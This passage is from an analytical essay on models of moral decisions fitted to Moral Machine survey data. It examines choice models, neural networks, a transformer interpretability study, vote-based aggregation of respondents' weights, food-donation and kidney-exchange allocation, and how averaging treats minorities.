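The researcher wants to know f − g, the real error of the choice model. Squaring both sides and averaging over the dilemmas gives

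average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ².

The product of f − g and ε averages to zero because the noise averages zero whatever the model's error is. Noise is most misleading when a researcher examines the largest errors, because in a long list of dilemmas these tend to have the most extreme noise.

Now replace the data with the network's prediction, n. Then n − g = (f − g) + (n − f), and

average of (n − g)² = average of (f − g)² + 2 × average of (f − g)(n − f) + average of (n − f)².

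The network's own error, n − f, replaces the noise. Agrawal and colleagues recommend comparing the two models once the last two terms sum to less than σ². A large enough dataset should reach this point, because more data make the network more accurate but do not make individual answers less noisy.

Suppose 30% of people would spare the left side in a dilemma, the choice model predicts 60%, and only ten people have responded. The observed share has a standard error of about 14 points, so the choice model's 30-point error could easily appear to be 15 or 45 points. If the network's predictions are typically off by 4 points, comparing the choice model's prediction with the network's instead will usually give an error between 26 and 34 points.

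Nobody can check the condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network predicted better than the choice model. Even when it does hold, the network helps only where its errors differ from those of the choice model. If the two make exactly the same errors, n equals g and the gap between them is always zero. The last two terms then add up to a negative number, which is smaller than σ², so the condition holds but the researcher learns nothing.

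The dilemma with the largest gap between Hybrid and the data shows why Agrawal and colleagues distrust raw errors. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and a dog and three cats are in the other lane. Over 99% of the 649 respondents apparently chose to kill the four humans. Hybrid predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, with as many pets as humans and no signals, and in each one between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents killed the humans. They concluded that the 99% was noise and that they should not change the model to fit it.

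Agrawal and colleagues are probably right to ignore the figure, but it can't be the kind of noise in the derivation. If the true share were 16.8%, 649 independent answers would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the recorded share is more than 50 standard errors away. A more likely cause is a recording error, or a person or program that answered the same dilemma hundreds of times. They don't trace the cause. Their later lists include another dilemma in which none of 1,124 respondents chose to kill the group on the left, although the network predicted that 44% would.

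Such cases hardly affect the network, because its prediction for one dilemma draws on many similar ones. For the same reason, it would miss a real exception that occurs in only one dilemma.

### The features that closed the gap

Hybrid and the network disagreed most about humans who cross on red in front of the car while an animal crosses legally in the other lane. When the human was a pregnant woman and the animal was a cat, 78% of respondents spared the woman. The network in the conference paper predicted 80%, and the choice model predicted 41%.

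A small example shows why the additive model fails here. Suppose a human is worth 1.0 and a cat 0.4, with a penalty of 0.6 for crossing on red and 0.3 for having to swerve. The woman's value is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1, less than the cat's, so the model gives her a 43% chance of being spared. Adding 1.6 to the weight of a human would bring the prediction close to 78%, but it would also raise the chance of sparing three people over two from 73% to 93%. Agrawal and colleagues instead added a feature that applies only to choices between humans and animals.

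The next group of errors concerned age. When there were no signals and the car was heading for a man, only 11% of respondents spared him over a boy, but the choice model predicted 42%. Agrawal and colleagues added a contrast between old and young, then four more for sex, fitness, status and number. The website's designers used these six contrasts to generate the dilemmas.

The six contrasts raised Hybrid's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.0% and its AUC from 0.814 to 0.823, closing a third of the accuracy gap to the network and about half of the AUC gap. In the conference paper, which used 12,478,340 decisions, the contrasts had closed nearly three-quarters of the accuracy gap. In three more rounds, Agrawal and colleagues set pregnant women and doctors against other humans, split age into finer contrasts, and combined the contrasts with the signals and the car's lane. The final choice model matches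 the network's accuracy of 76.8% and almost matches its AUC (0.830 against 0.833).

An automatic search for features did worse. Agrawal and colleagues started a second model with 1,562 features, including two-way and three-way interactions, and repeatedly removed those whose weights might be zero. The final model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%. A contrast such as old against young depends on all the characters on both sides at once, so combinations of two or three features can't express it.

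The final model has 211 weights, compared with 22 in the model it replaced, and many of them overlap. A man's own weight (0.339) is almost the same as a dog's (0.333) because the preference for humans is now in a separate weight of 1.034 for the contrast between humans and animals. Agrawal and colleagues call the model entirely interpretable, and every weight does have a name, but readers can no longer tell a character's value from a single weight, and the relative value of two characters depends on who else is in the dilemma.

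The contrasts may also reflect a mixture of people rather than how any one person judges. Agrawal and colleagues fit one set of weights to everybody. Suppose half the respondents value each child 2.0 above each elderly person, while the other half are indifferent to age. With one child against one elderly person, 88% of the first half and 50% of the second spare the child, or 69% overall. With five against five, nearly all of the first half spare the children, but the overall share rises only to 75%. A single additive model fitted to the 69% would predict 98% for five against five. The model would seem to need an age contrast that ignores numbers, even though every respondent in the example adds up weights. Fitting the contrasts in a model with individual weights would show how much of the improvement comes from differences between people.

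*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* compares a network with the hierarchical model on simulated respondents who all choose by adding up weights. The network predicted better when the weights had a skewed distribution in the population, even though the simulated choices involved no interactions, so a network's better predictions do not by themselves show that people's choices involve interactions.

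### Three effects tested on new respondents

Agrawal and colleagues tested three patterns from the comparison on new people, preregistering their predictions before collecting the data. They recruited 2,086 respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and planned to keep 1,956 after excluding inattentive ones. Each respondent judged 28 dilemmas. Fourteen tested the predictions, nine added variety, and five checked attention by offering a choice between sparing and killing everyone. They tested each prediction with a separate set of 24 dilemmas, and each dilemma received 326 answers, or 489 in the test about children.

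Agrawal and colleagues call the first pattern criminal dehumanization. Respondents chose between sparing a dog and sparing a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an elderly man or an ordinary man. Depending on the signal and the car's lane, they spared the criminal 63% to 78% of the time and the other three 79% to 91% of the time. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Website visitors had spared the criminal only 37% to 56% of the time.

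A low weight for criminals could explain part of this. But Agrawal and colleagues found that the model also needed a separate feature for criminals against animals, and they infer that respondents deny criminals a protection they give to other humans. That inference may be too strong, since most of the new respondents still preferred saving the criminal to saving the dog. They may simply have thought the criminal was a bad person. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about punishment from six preregistered studies.

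The second pattern, the age of responsibility, concerns children who cross illegally. In an additive model, a choice between a girl and an elderly woman does not change if a woman joins each side, because the two additions cancel. But respondents on the website spared a lone child crossing on red 64% to 72% of the time, and a child with an adult only 52% to 61%. When the child's side was crossing legally, adding the adult made almost no difference. Agrawal and colleagues compare this pattern to the legal principle that children often lack the guilty mind a conviction requires.

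The features of Kim and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. They count everyone who crosses on red, so a girl and a woman together incur the penalty twice, while Hybrid applies it once per side. If this explanation were right, the elderly pair would also incur a double penalty when they cross on red, and respondents would then spare the girl and the woman more often than the girl alone. The website's data show no such increase, which favours the responsibility explanation.

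In the new experiment, three of the four differences that Agrawal and colleagues predicted were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they predicted no difference showed none. The direction of the differences is unclear, because the supplementary table gives the higher survival rates to children with an adult, the opposite of the pattern in the article and in the website's data. Swapped column headings would explain this, but if the headings are correct, the experiment found the reverse of the predicted effect.

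The third pattern, asymmetric responsibility, appeared in dilemmas between a man and a woman or between a large person and an athlete. When there were no signals and the car was heading for the woman or the athlete, respondents spared that person at about the average of the rates for legal and illegal crossings. When there were no signals and the car was heading for the man or the large person, they spared that person much less often than the corresponding average. For example, they spared an adult man 14% of the time, compared with an average of 25%. All eight tests matched Agrawal and colleagues' predictions. The researchers suggest that respondents want to spare the woman and so assume that the man in front of the car is at fault.

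The logistic curve can produce the same pattern without any such reasoning. Suppose respondents spare the man 14% of the time without signals, and that a green light adds 1.7 to his advantage while a red light subtracts 1.7. The shares become 47% and 3%, which average 25%, as in the experiment. For a woman in the car's path, whom respondents spared 55% of the time, the same shifts give an average of 53%, while the observed average was 50%. Agrawal and colleagues first noticed the asymmetry when they compared a fitted logistic model with the network, so the curve may not explain all of it. But they compared only percentages in their experiment, which isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

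### Inside a transformer

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of their input. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) built a small transformer for Moral Machine dilemmas, with two layers, two attention heads per layer and about 104,000 adjustable numbers. Its input has 23 entries for each side, one for each character or circumstance. Each entry records what the character or circumstance is, how many there are and which side it belongs to. Goel and colleagues run each dilemma with the sides in both orders and average the results, because the order could affect the prediction.

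Goel and colleagues used 5.4 million decisions by people who had completed the website's survey and held back 1.7 million for testing. The transformer predicted 77.1% of the test decisions correctly, and a version with a third layer and more heads reached 77.5%. These figures can't show an advantage over additive weights, because they report no additive model on the same data and used a different selection of decisions from Agrawal and colleagues.

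Goel and colleagues examined the transformer's predictions on 20,000 artificial dilemmas. The presence of a pregnant woman raised the predicted probability of sparing a side by 12 points, and a criminal lowered it by 10. An elderly woman lowered it by 6 points and a cat by 5, although website visitors strongly preferred humans to pets. The measure adjusts for group size, so it depends partly on which other characters the artificial dilemmas contain.

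Goel and colleagues also looked for where particular biases arise. Attention in the first layer was most closely related to the bias against criminals, and attention in the second to the preference for humans over animals. They take this to mean that the first layer detects striking characters and the second compares the two sides. But the measure is a correlation multiplied by a variance, so it doesn't show that either layer causes the bias it is related to. They suggest correcting the bias against criminals at the attention head where it is strongest, but don't report trying it.

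A more direct test is to switch off parts of the network. Goel and colleagues first derived a weight for each character from the transformer's own choices and used the weighted sums to label real dilemmas. They identified 45 of the 256 units in one part of the second layer as the circuit responsible for these sums. Switching these units off reduced the transformer's agreement with the labels only from 92.1% to 90.8%. By their calculation, the circuit accounts for about 8% of the agreement above chance, so most of the computation must happen elsewhere or have backups. The 92.1% agreement is more informative about additive weights, because it shows that a simple weighted sum reproduces more than nine in ten of the transformer's choices, even though the transformer could represent complicated interactions.

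### Moral principles or habits of response?

Agrawal and colleagues have a good argument that their method yields insight as well as accuracy. They used it to turn a table of errors into specific predictions about people who had never seen the website, and most of these predictions were correct. Their proposed explanations also connect the choices to ideas in law and psychology that a network's raw output would not contain.

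But people can respond just as regularly out of habit as on moral principle. In most of the website's dilemmas, the two sides differ in one main respect, such as age, so respondents may guess what a dilemma is about and answer that question while paying less attention to the traffic signals. The contrasts would capture this habit very well, but they would also capture a sincere belief that age matters more than a red light. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the experiment with new people, but this doesn't separate the two explanations because they made the new dilemmas with the website's own design tool.

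Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on a large online dataset of gambling choices predicted laboratory choices poorly, and vice versa. Online choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was clearly better. Adding guessing and other decision noise to a network trained on laboratory data accounted for more than half of the difference. A researcher who assumed the online network showed how people value gambles would have mistaken careless answers for preferences.

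The method also relies on researchers to notice and name patterns in the errors. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, call this the "method of staring" and give the task to a language model, which rewrites the choice model in computer code. After five rounds, the best rewritten models predicted choices between products with expert ratings as well as the network that guided them. Binz and colleagues have not tried this on moral dilemmas. Automation would speed up the search for features, but researchers would still have to test whether a feature reflects a moral view, for instance by describing the same dilemmas in words instead of icons and checking whether the interaction remains.

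## How does the voting-based system choose an outcome?

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted moral weights in order to make decisions with them. Philosophers have argued for centuries about which ethical principles are correct. Noothigattu and colleagues propose to automate decisions without waiting for an answer, by combining the opinions of many people. Conitzer and colleagues had already suggested, in a position paper, that models of people's moral values could vote on what to do. The voting-based system puts this idea into practice in four steps:

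1. Collect comparisons between pairs of alternatives from many respondents.
2. Fit a choice model to each respondent's answers.
3. Average everyone's weights into a single set, the summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the alternative with the highest value in the summary model.

The first three steps take place in advance because a car in an emergency has only a fraction of a second to act. That is too little time to run 1.3 million models, but the car can easily calculate one weighted sum for each alternative.

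### Fitting and averaging the weights

The system uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model. In this model, the value of an alternative x to a respondent is β · x, the weighted sum of its features, plus random noise. The noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of ½, and it is independent for each alternative. The difference between two noise terms therefore has a variance of 1, and the probability of choosing x over z is

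P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. A difference in value of 0.7, which gave a probability of 67% on the logistic curve, gives 76% here, so we can't directly compare weights from the two kinds of model.

To fit the model, Noothigattu and colleagues look for the weights that make a respondent's answers most probable. If the respondent chose xⱼ and rejected zⱼ in comparison j, the log-likelihood is

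L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β · (xⱼ − zⱼ)).

Suppose there is only one feature, and one alternative always has one more unit of it than the other. A respondent chooses the alternative with more of the feature in three of four comparisons. The log-likelihood is then 3 log Φ(β) + log Φ(−β), where β is the feature's weight. It is −2.77 for a weight of 0 and −3.85 for a weight of 2. Its maximum is −2.25, at a weight of about 0.67, where Φ(β) is 75%. Because the function is concave, a computer can search for the maximum without getting stuck at a lower peak. This makes it practical to fit a separate model to each of over a million respondents.

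The summary model's weights are the plain average:

β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

Ideally, the summary would reproduce the mixture of rankings that the individual models produce, but no simple formula gives the weights that come closest. Noothigattu and colleagues instead try to match the respondents' average values. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and prove that averaging the individual models' weights minimises it for every alternative.

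The best single set of weights can still describe a divided population poorly. In the slides *Ethical Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Ravikumar, one of the system's designers, describes the goal as a "consensus" model, but the average may match nobody's view, as with the group norm of two opposed camps.

### Why the choice of voting rule stops mattering

The fourth step compares a few numbers and doesn't appear to involve a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues justify it with a theorem about elections.

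Because the summary model includes noise, it gives every possible ranking of the alternatives some probability. Noothigattu and colleagues treat each probability as the share of imagined voters who hold that ranking. If the ranking "a, then b, then c" has a probability of 0.3, 30% of these voters hold it. They can then apply a voting rule, a procedure that picks a winner from many rankings.

Different voting rules often pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose 40% of voters rank three alternatives A, B, C, another 35% rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25% rank them B, C, A. Under plurality, which counts only first places, A wins with 40%. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. On average, B gets 1.25 points per voter, C gets 0.95 and A gets 0.80, so B wins and A comes last.

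The theorem shows that this conflict can't arise in the summary model's electorate. It relies on a relation called swap-dominance. An alternative a swap-dominates another alternative b if every ranking that places a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, the alternative with the higher average value always swap-dominates the other. Let the average values be μ_a and μ_b, and take two possible values, u₁ and u₂, with u₁ larger than u₂. We compare how likely it is that a has the value u₁ and b has u₂ with how likely the reverse is. The ratio of the two probability densities is

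e^(2(u₁ − u₂)(μ_a − μ_b)).

This ratio is at least 1 whenever μ_a is at least as high as μ_b. The noise for the other alternatives is independent, so it doesn't affect the ratio. Any ranking with a above b is therefore at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

Noothigattu and colleagues then need to assume that the voting rule is monotonic and neutral. Under a monotonic rule, a winner that rises in voters' rankings still wins, and its rise doesn't turn a loser into a winner. A neutral rule treats all alternatives alike, so exchanging two names on every ballot exchanges them in the result. Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules meet both conditions.

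An election with two alternatives shows how the proof works. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer a and 40 prefer b, but the rule elects b alone. Now let 20 of a's supporters switch to b. Since the rule is monotonic, b must still win alone. But b now has 60 supporters and a has 40, which is the original election with the names exchanged, so a neutral rule must elect a. This contradiction means the rule must have accepted a in the original election. With more alternatives, swap-dominance allows the same exchange for each pair of rankings that differ only in the positions of a and b.

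The alternative with the highest summary value therefore wins or ties for first under every monotonic and neutral rule, so the designers don't have to choose between rules or simulate an election.

However, the theorem applies only after the averaging step. The voters in the summary model's electorate all share the same average values and differ only by random noise. No single Thurstone-Mosteller model can produce the earlier electorate, in which plurality elects A and the Borda count elects B. If real respondents are divided in this way, the choice of voting rule matters a great deal, but averaging removes their disagreement.

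Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that the system is stable, which means removing alternatives from the list doesn't change the choice as long as a winner remains. The Borda count alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. For each pair of voters, one from each half, x gets 6 points and y gets 5, so x wins. Without u and v, y wins with 3 points to x's 2. A car using this rule could switch from x to y because two manoeuvres it would not have chosen became unavailable.

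With the summary model, the Borda count always selects the alternatives with the highest average value, so removing losing alternatives does not change the result. The same is true of the Copeland rule, which elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. This stability matters only when a car has three or more options. The website's dilemmas always have two, and with two options all these rules are equivalent to a simple majority vote.

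### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on 20 simulated respondents, whose true weights on 10 features they knew. Each test dilemma had five alternatives. To check the learning step, they held two Borda elections for each dilemma, one using the respondents' true weights and one using weights fitted to their simulated answers. The two elections had the same winner 84.3% of the time when each respondent had made 30 comparisons and 92.4% of the time with 100, compared with 20% for random guessing.

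To check the averaging step, they took the true weights and compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda election among the individual models. Agreement rose with the number of respondents, up to 93.9%. They also varied the set-up:

| Simulation | Learning, 30 comparisons each | Learning, 100 comparisons each | Averaging, highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
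| 40 respondents | 89.3% | 94.9% | not varied |
| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

The version with 20 features most resembles the Moral Machine, which has 23. Elections with the true weights and with the fitted weights produced different outcomes in a quarter of the dilemmas, even when each respondent made 30 comparisons, about twice as many as visitors to the website made.

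The simulation was also favourable to averaging because Noothigattu and colleagues drew the respondents' weights from a symmetric bell curve around a common mean. In a large population of this kind, the majority always prefers whichever of two alternatives has the higher average value. Averaging can then go wrong only because samples are small or there are more than two alternatives. A simulated population with two unequal camps would have been a harder test.

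For the Moral Machine data, the researchers compared the summary model with an election among the 1.3 million fitted models. Since a full election would take too long, they repeatedly drew a random respondent and then a random ranking from that respondent's model, and applied the Borda count to the sampled rankings. Across 3,000 test instances, the summary model picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% with ten.

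These figures measure how well the summary reproduces a vote among the fitted models. They do not measure agreement with actual people or moral correctness. The summary and the vote use the same fitted weights, so any error in the weights affects both. If a programming mistake had reversed the sign of every weight, the system would choose the wrong side of nearly every dilemma, yet it would still agree with the vote 98.2% of the time with two alternatives.

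Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the learning step in the same way on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows how the actual respondents would vote together on a new dilemma. They could have set aside some of each person's answers and predicted them, as Kim and colleagues did, but they report no such test. The additive model that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to 15 million decisions predicted about 76% of them, so this kind of model is much worse at predicting people than the 98.2% might suggest.

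### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

On average, each respondent in the dataset made 14 comparisons, and the system fits 23 weights to them. These answers can't determine the weights.

One of the 23 features is the total number of characters, which is the sum of the 20 character counts. Suppose we add 0.5 to the weight of every character type and subtract 0.5 from the weight on the total. An alternative with three characters gains 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and loses the same amount, so its value doesn't change. This is true of every alternative, so no amount of data could distinguish the two sets of weights. The overlap doesn't affect the system's choices, but it means the weight on a doctor, for example, has no meaning by itself.

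That leaves at most 22 features that can vary independently, and the shortage of answers does affect choices. An answer to a comparison between x and z is evidence about only one number, β · (x − z). Fourteen answers therefore constrain at most 14 combinations of weights, leaving at least eight free. If a respondent's session contained no male doctor, the answers are equally probable whether the weight on male doctors is 5 or −5. The fitting software must still assign a weight, and a method that starts at zero and climbs the log-likelihood leaves it at zero. Another starting point would produce a different weight and sometimes a different choice in a dilemma with a male doctor.

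The best-fitting weights also grow without limit, as they do whenever a model can reproduce all of a respondent's answers. In practice, the computer stops fitting at some point, and the size of the weights depends on when it stops. The size matters because the next step adds different people's weights together.

### Averaging counts intensity

A vote limits the influence of each respondent, but an average has no such limit. Suppose three respondents have weights of 1, 1 and −4 on a single feature, and the first option has one unit more of it than the second. Their models give these results:

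| | Weight | Share for the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 84% |
| Respondent 3 | −4 | under 0.01% |
| Vote among the three models | | 56% |
| Averaged model | −0.67 | 25% |

A vote among the models favours the first option by 56% to 44%. The average weight is (1 + 1 − 4) / 3 = −0.67, so the averaged model, which the system uses to decide, favours the second option by 75% to 25%. If the third respondent's weight were −2, the average would be zero and the vote would be 57% to 43%. Changing that weight from −2 to −4 lowers the first option's share of the vote by less than one percentage point, but it moves the system from a tie to choosing the second option.

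Some people would see this as an advantage. If the third respondent really cares four times as much as each of the others, the total benefit may be greater when that respondent gets their way. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a bound on how much total benefit a vote can sacrifice. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, a close relative of Thurstone-Mosteller with a different noise distribution. In this model, the best alternative provides at most

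β (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the total utility of a Borda winner. Here β is a single number that measures how strongly people's choices depend on differences in utility. For β = 5, the bound is about 5.1, so a Borda winner could provide as little as a fifth of the achievable utility. The bound grows with β, since a slight preference and a strong one produce nearly the same votes when people answer very consistently.

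Averaging would avoid this loss only if everyone's weights measured how much they care on a common scale. But fitted weights also depend on how consistently a person answers. If two people care equally about children but one answers with twice as much noise, her weights will be half as large, and she will have half the influence on the average.

The problem gets worse when each respondent answers only a few dilemmas. A respondent whose answers all happen to be consistent can have very large weights, while one who clicked on the wrong picture once may have modest ones. The −4 in the example could reflect a deep conviction or result from four answers that all went the same way.

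One remedy is to rescale each respondent's weights to the same overall size before averaging. In the example, the weights would become 1, 1 and −1, with an average of 0.33, and the system would choose the first option, as the vote does. But rescaling also removes any real differences in how much people care.

In the Moral Machine test with two alternatives, the summary and the vote disagreed in 54 of 3,000 instances (1.8%), so reversals seem to be rare in this dataset. Noothigattu and colleagues don't say how they generated the instances or which ones produced the disagreements. The disagreements might be in close votes, where a reversal matters little, or concentrated in one kind of dilemma.

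### The designers' replies

Noothigattu and colleagues think later versions of the system could correct some of these weaknesses. They accept that visitors to the website may have known little about the dilemmas or answered hastily, but they expect much of the resulting noise to cancel when the system combines over a million models. This is a good reply to the concern about random mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong picture, because errors that go equally in both directions hardly change the average.

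However, errors in the same direction don't cancel. Suppose everyone gives doctors a weight of 0.4, but only half the sessions contain any evidence about doctors, and the software leaves the weight at zero in the rest. The average will be about 0.2, no matter how many people visit the website.

To address the lack of data, they point to the shared priors in Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model. Such priors also keep weights from growing without limit, which reduces the influence of respondents who only appear extreme.

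They also suggest improving the system by summarising the population with a few models instead of one. In the example with three respondents, a two-model summary could give two thirds of the electorate a weight of 1 and one third a weight of −4, which would reproduce the 56% to 44% vote exactly. But the theorem about voting rules would no longer apply, so the designers would have to choose a rule, and the system might lose its stability and some of its speed.

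The system is also meant as a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't specify what to do. Noothigattu and colleagues imagine engineers adding ethical and legal principles over time and using the public's preferences only where those principles don't settle the choice. This would limit how often the system decides, but it wouldn't make its decisions more accurate.

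"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" acknowledges that the choice of features is contentious. The Moral Machine website's features include gender and profession, which many people think should not determine who lives. The features also leave out the probability and severity of injuries, which a real car would have to consider.

### A vote on food donations

Noothigattu and colleagues cite a second application of their approach to show that better data can solve some of these problems. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff allocated the donations by hand, sometimes more than 100 each in a day, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

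The voters were 23 stakeholders: three employees, eight representatives of recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. People who eat the donated food didn't take part, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

Each participant spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and explaining the choices aloud. The recipients differed in up to eight features, including travel time, poverty rate and the time since they last received a donation. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions. Weights for eight features are much easier to estimate from a participant's 100 answers than weights for 23 features are from a Moral Machine visitor's 14 answers.

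Lee and colleagues fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers and tested the models on 50 new comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the accuracy as roughly 90%, based on an earlier manuscript. In the published results, accuracy for the 14 participants with complete data ranged from 56% to 94% and averaged about 83%. The researchers noticed that accuracy was low for people who said they applied their rules inconsistently.

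Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared their rules with the fitted model, ten preferred the model and five preferred their rules. One man chose his rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. Visitors to the Moral Machine cannot reject the fitted weights in this way.

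The food system has no summary model. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. This takes about five seconds, which is fast enough for a food delivery but too slow for a car about to crash. Because the system combines ranks rather than weights, a participant with very large weights has no more influence than one with small weights who ranks the organisations in the same order. Lee and colleagues did average the participants' weights, after normalising them, to show each group what the others valued.

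Votes were weighted by role, because all but one of the participants thought that a person's influence should depend on it. On average, they gave employees 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three employees and six donors, one employee has more than eight times the influence of one donor. An employee sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

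Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its top choices with the employees' actual decisions. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives everything, fell from 68 under the employees' decisions to 42 under the system's. Random allocation would have produced 32. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

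On past data, the system therefore made the distribution more equal without longer journeys, but Lee and colleagues had not yet deployed it. It is less clear how much the vote contributed, because staff had tended to choose organisations they remembered, and almost any formula that includes the date of the last donation would reduce this tendency. Comparing the system with one employee's model, or with a simple formula, would show what the other participants' votes add.

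### Kidney exchange without a vote

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) also turned people's comparisons into decisions, but without individual models or a vote. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the combination of trades that gives the most patients a kidney. When several combinations help equally many patients, the algorithm has to break the tie.

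Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which attributes a policy should consider. They chose the three most popular kinds and gave each two values: age 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. This makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, so the researchers had direct evidence on every comparison.

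They pooled all 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, in which each profile i has a score p and

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks has a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission has 0.24. A 70-year-old who drinks heavily and has had skin cancer has 0.003. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the combination with the highest total score among those that reach this number. It never reduces the number of transplants to help a preferred patient, because respondents had compared only individual patients, not groups of different sizes.

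In five-year simulations, the usual algorithm matched about 62% of patients with each profile. The adapted algorithm matched about as many patients overall, but it matched those with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs with blood types that are hard to match.

This study of kidney patients prompted Noothigattu and colleagues to warn against reading choice probabilities as degrees of value. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry, so they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the profiles in the same order. The results hardly changed, which suggests that only the order of the profiles matters when scores are used to break ties.

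The warning applies even more strongly to the voting-based system. If a respondent has a 90% probability of choosing one alternative over another, the Thurstone-Mosteller model turns this into a difference in value of 1.28. The averaging step then adds that number to other people's as if it measured how much the respondent cares. The size of the numbers can then decide the outcome, as in the example with weights of 1, 1 and −4.

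Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange. They recruited respondents from an online task marketplace, who had no medical advice on, for example, the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission. They recommend that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff help set any weights a hospital would use.

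## Does averaging moral weights treat minorities fairly?

The voting-based system applies one set of weights to every dilemma, so people whose values differ from the average could lose repeatedly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how often this would happen to a minority. In their model, a minority wins less than its share of disputes even when everyone is honest, and it does worst when it disagrees most with the majority.

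The model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. Respondents report their weights directly instead of answering dilemmas, and they always prefer the alternative with the higher value. Every weight vector has a length of 1, so nobody gains influence through larger weights, as the respondent with a weight of −4 did in the earlier example. Feffer and colleagues look only at disputed dilemmas, in which the groups want different outcomes, and ask what share of these dilemmas the minority wins.

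### The angle between two groups

Suppose the alternatives have two features, one for sparing pedestrians rather than passengers and one for sparing the young. The majority cares only about the first, so its weights are (1, 0). The minority would rather spare passengers and also favours the young, so its weights are (−0.87, 0.50). The angle between the two weight vectors is 150 degrees.

A respondent with weights θ prefers alternative x to alternative y if θ · (x − y) is positive, which happens when the difference x − y points less than 90 degrees away from θ. The line at right angles to θ therefore separates the differences for which the respondent prefers x from those for which they prefer y. This line turns with the weights, and the two groups' weights are 150 degrees apart. The groups therefore disagree about every difference that falls in two opposite wedges between their lines, each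 150 degrees wide.

Feffer and colleagues assume that the alternatives have a spherically symmetric distribution, which means that differences are equally likely to point in every direction. If the angle between the groups is φ degrees, the two wedges take up 2φ of the 360 degrees, so

probability of disagreement = 2φ / 360 = φ / 180.

At 150 degrees, the groups disagree about 83% of dilemmas. The formula also works for more than two features, because only the part of a difference that lies in the plane of the two arrows can make the groups disagree.

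Now suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population. The averaged weights are

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.87, 0.50) = (0.44, 0.15).

This arrow points 18.8 degrees away from the majority's. By the same formula, the averaged weights go against the majority in 18.8 / 180, or 10.5%, of dilemmas. Since there are only two options, the minority wins each of these. It therefore wins 10.5 of every 83.3 disputes, or 12.5%. We can get the same result by dividing the two angles, 18.8 / 150. Other angles give these results for a 30% minority:

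| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Angle between the average and the majority | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

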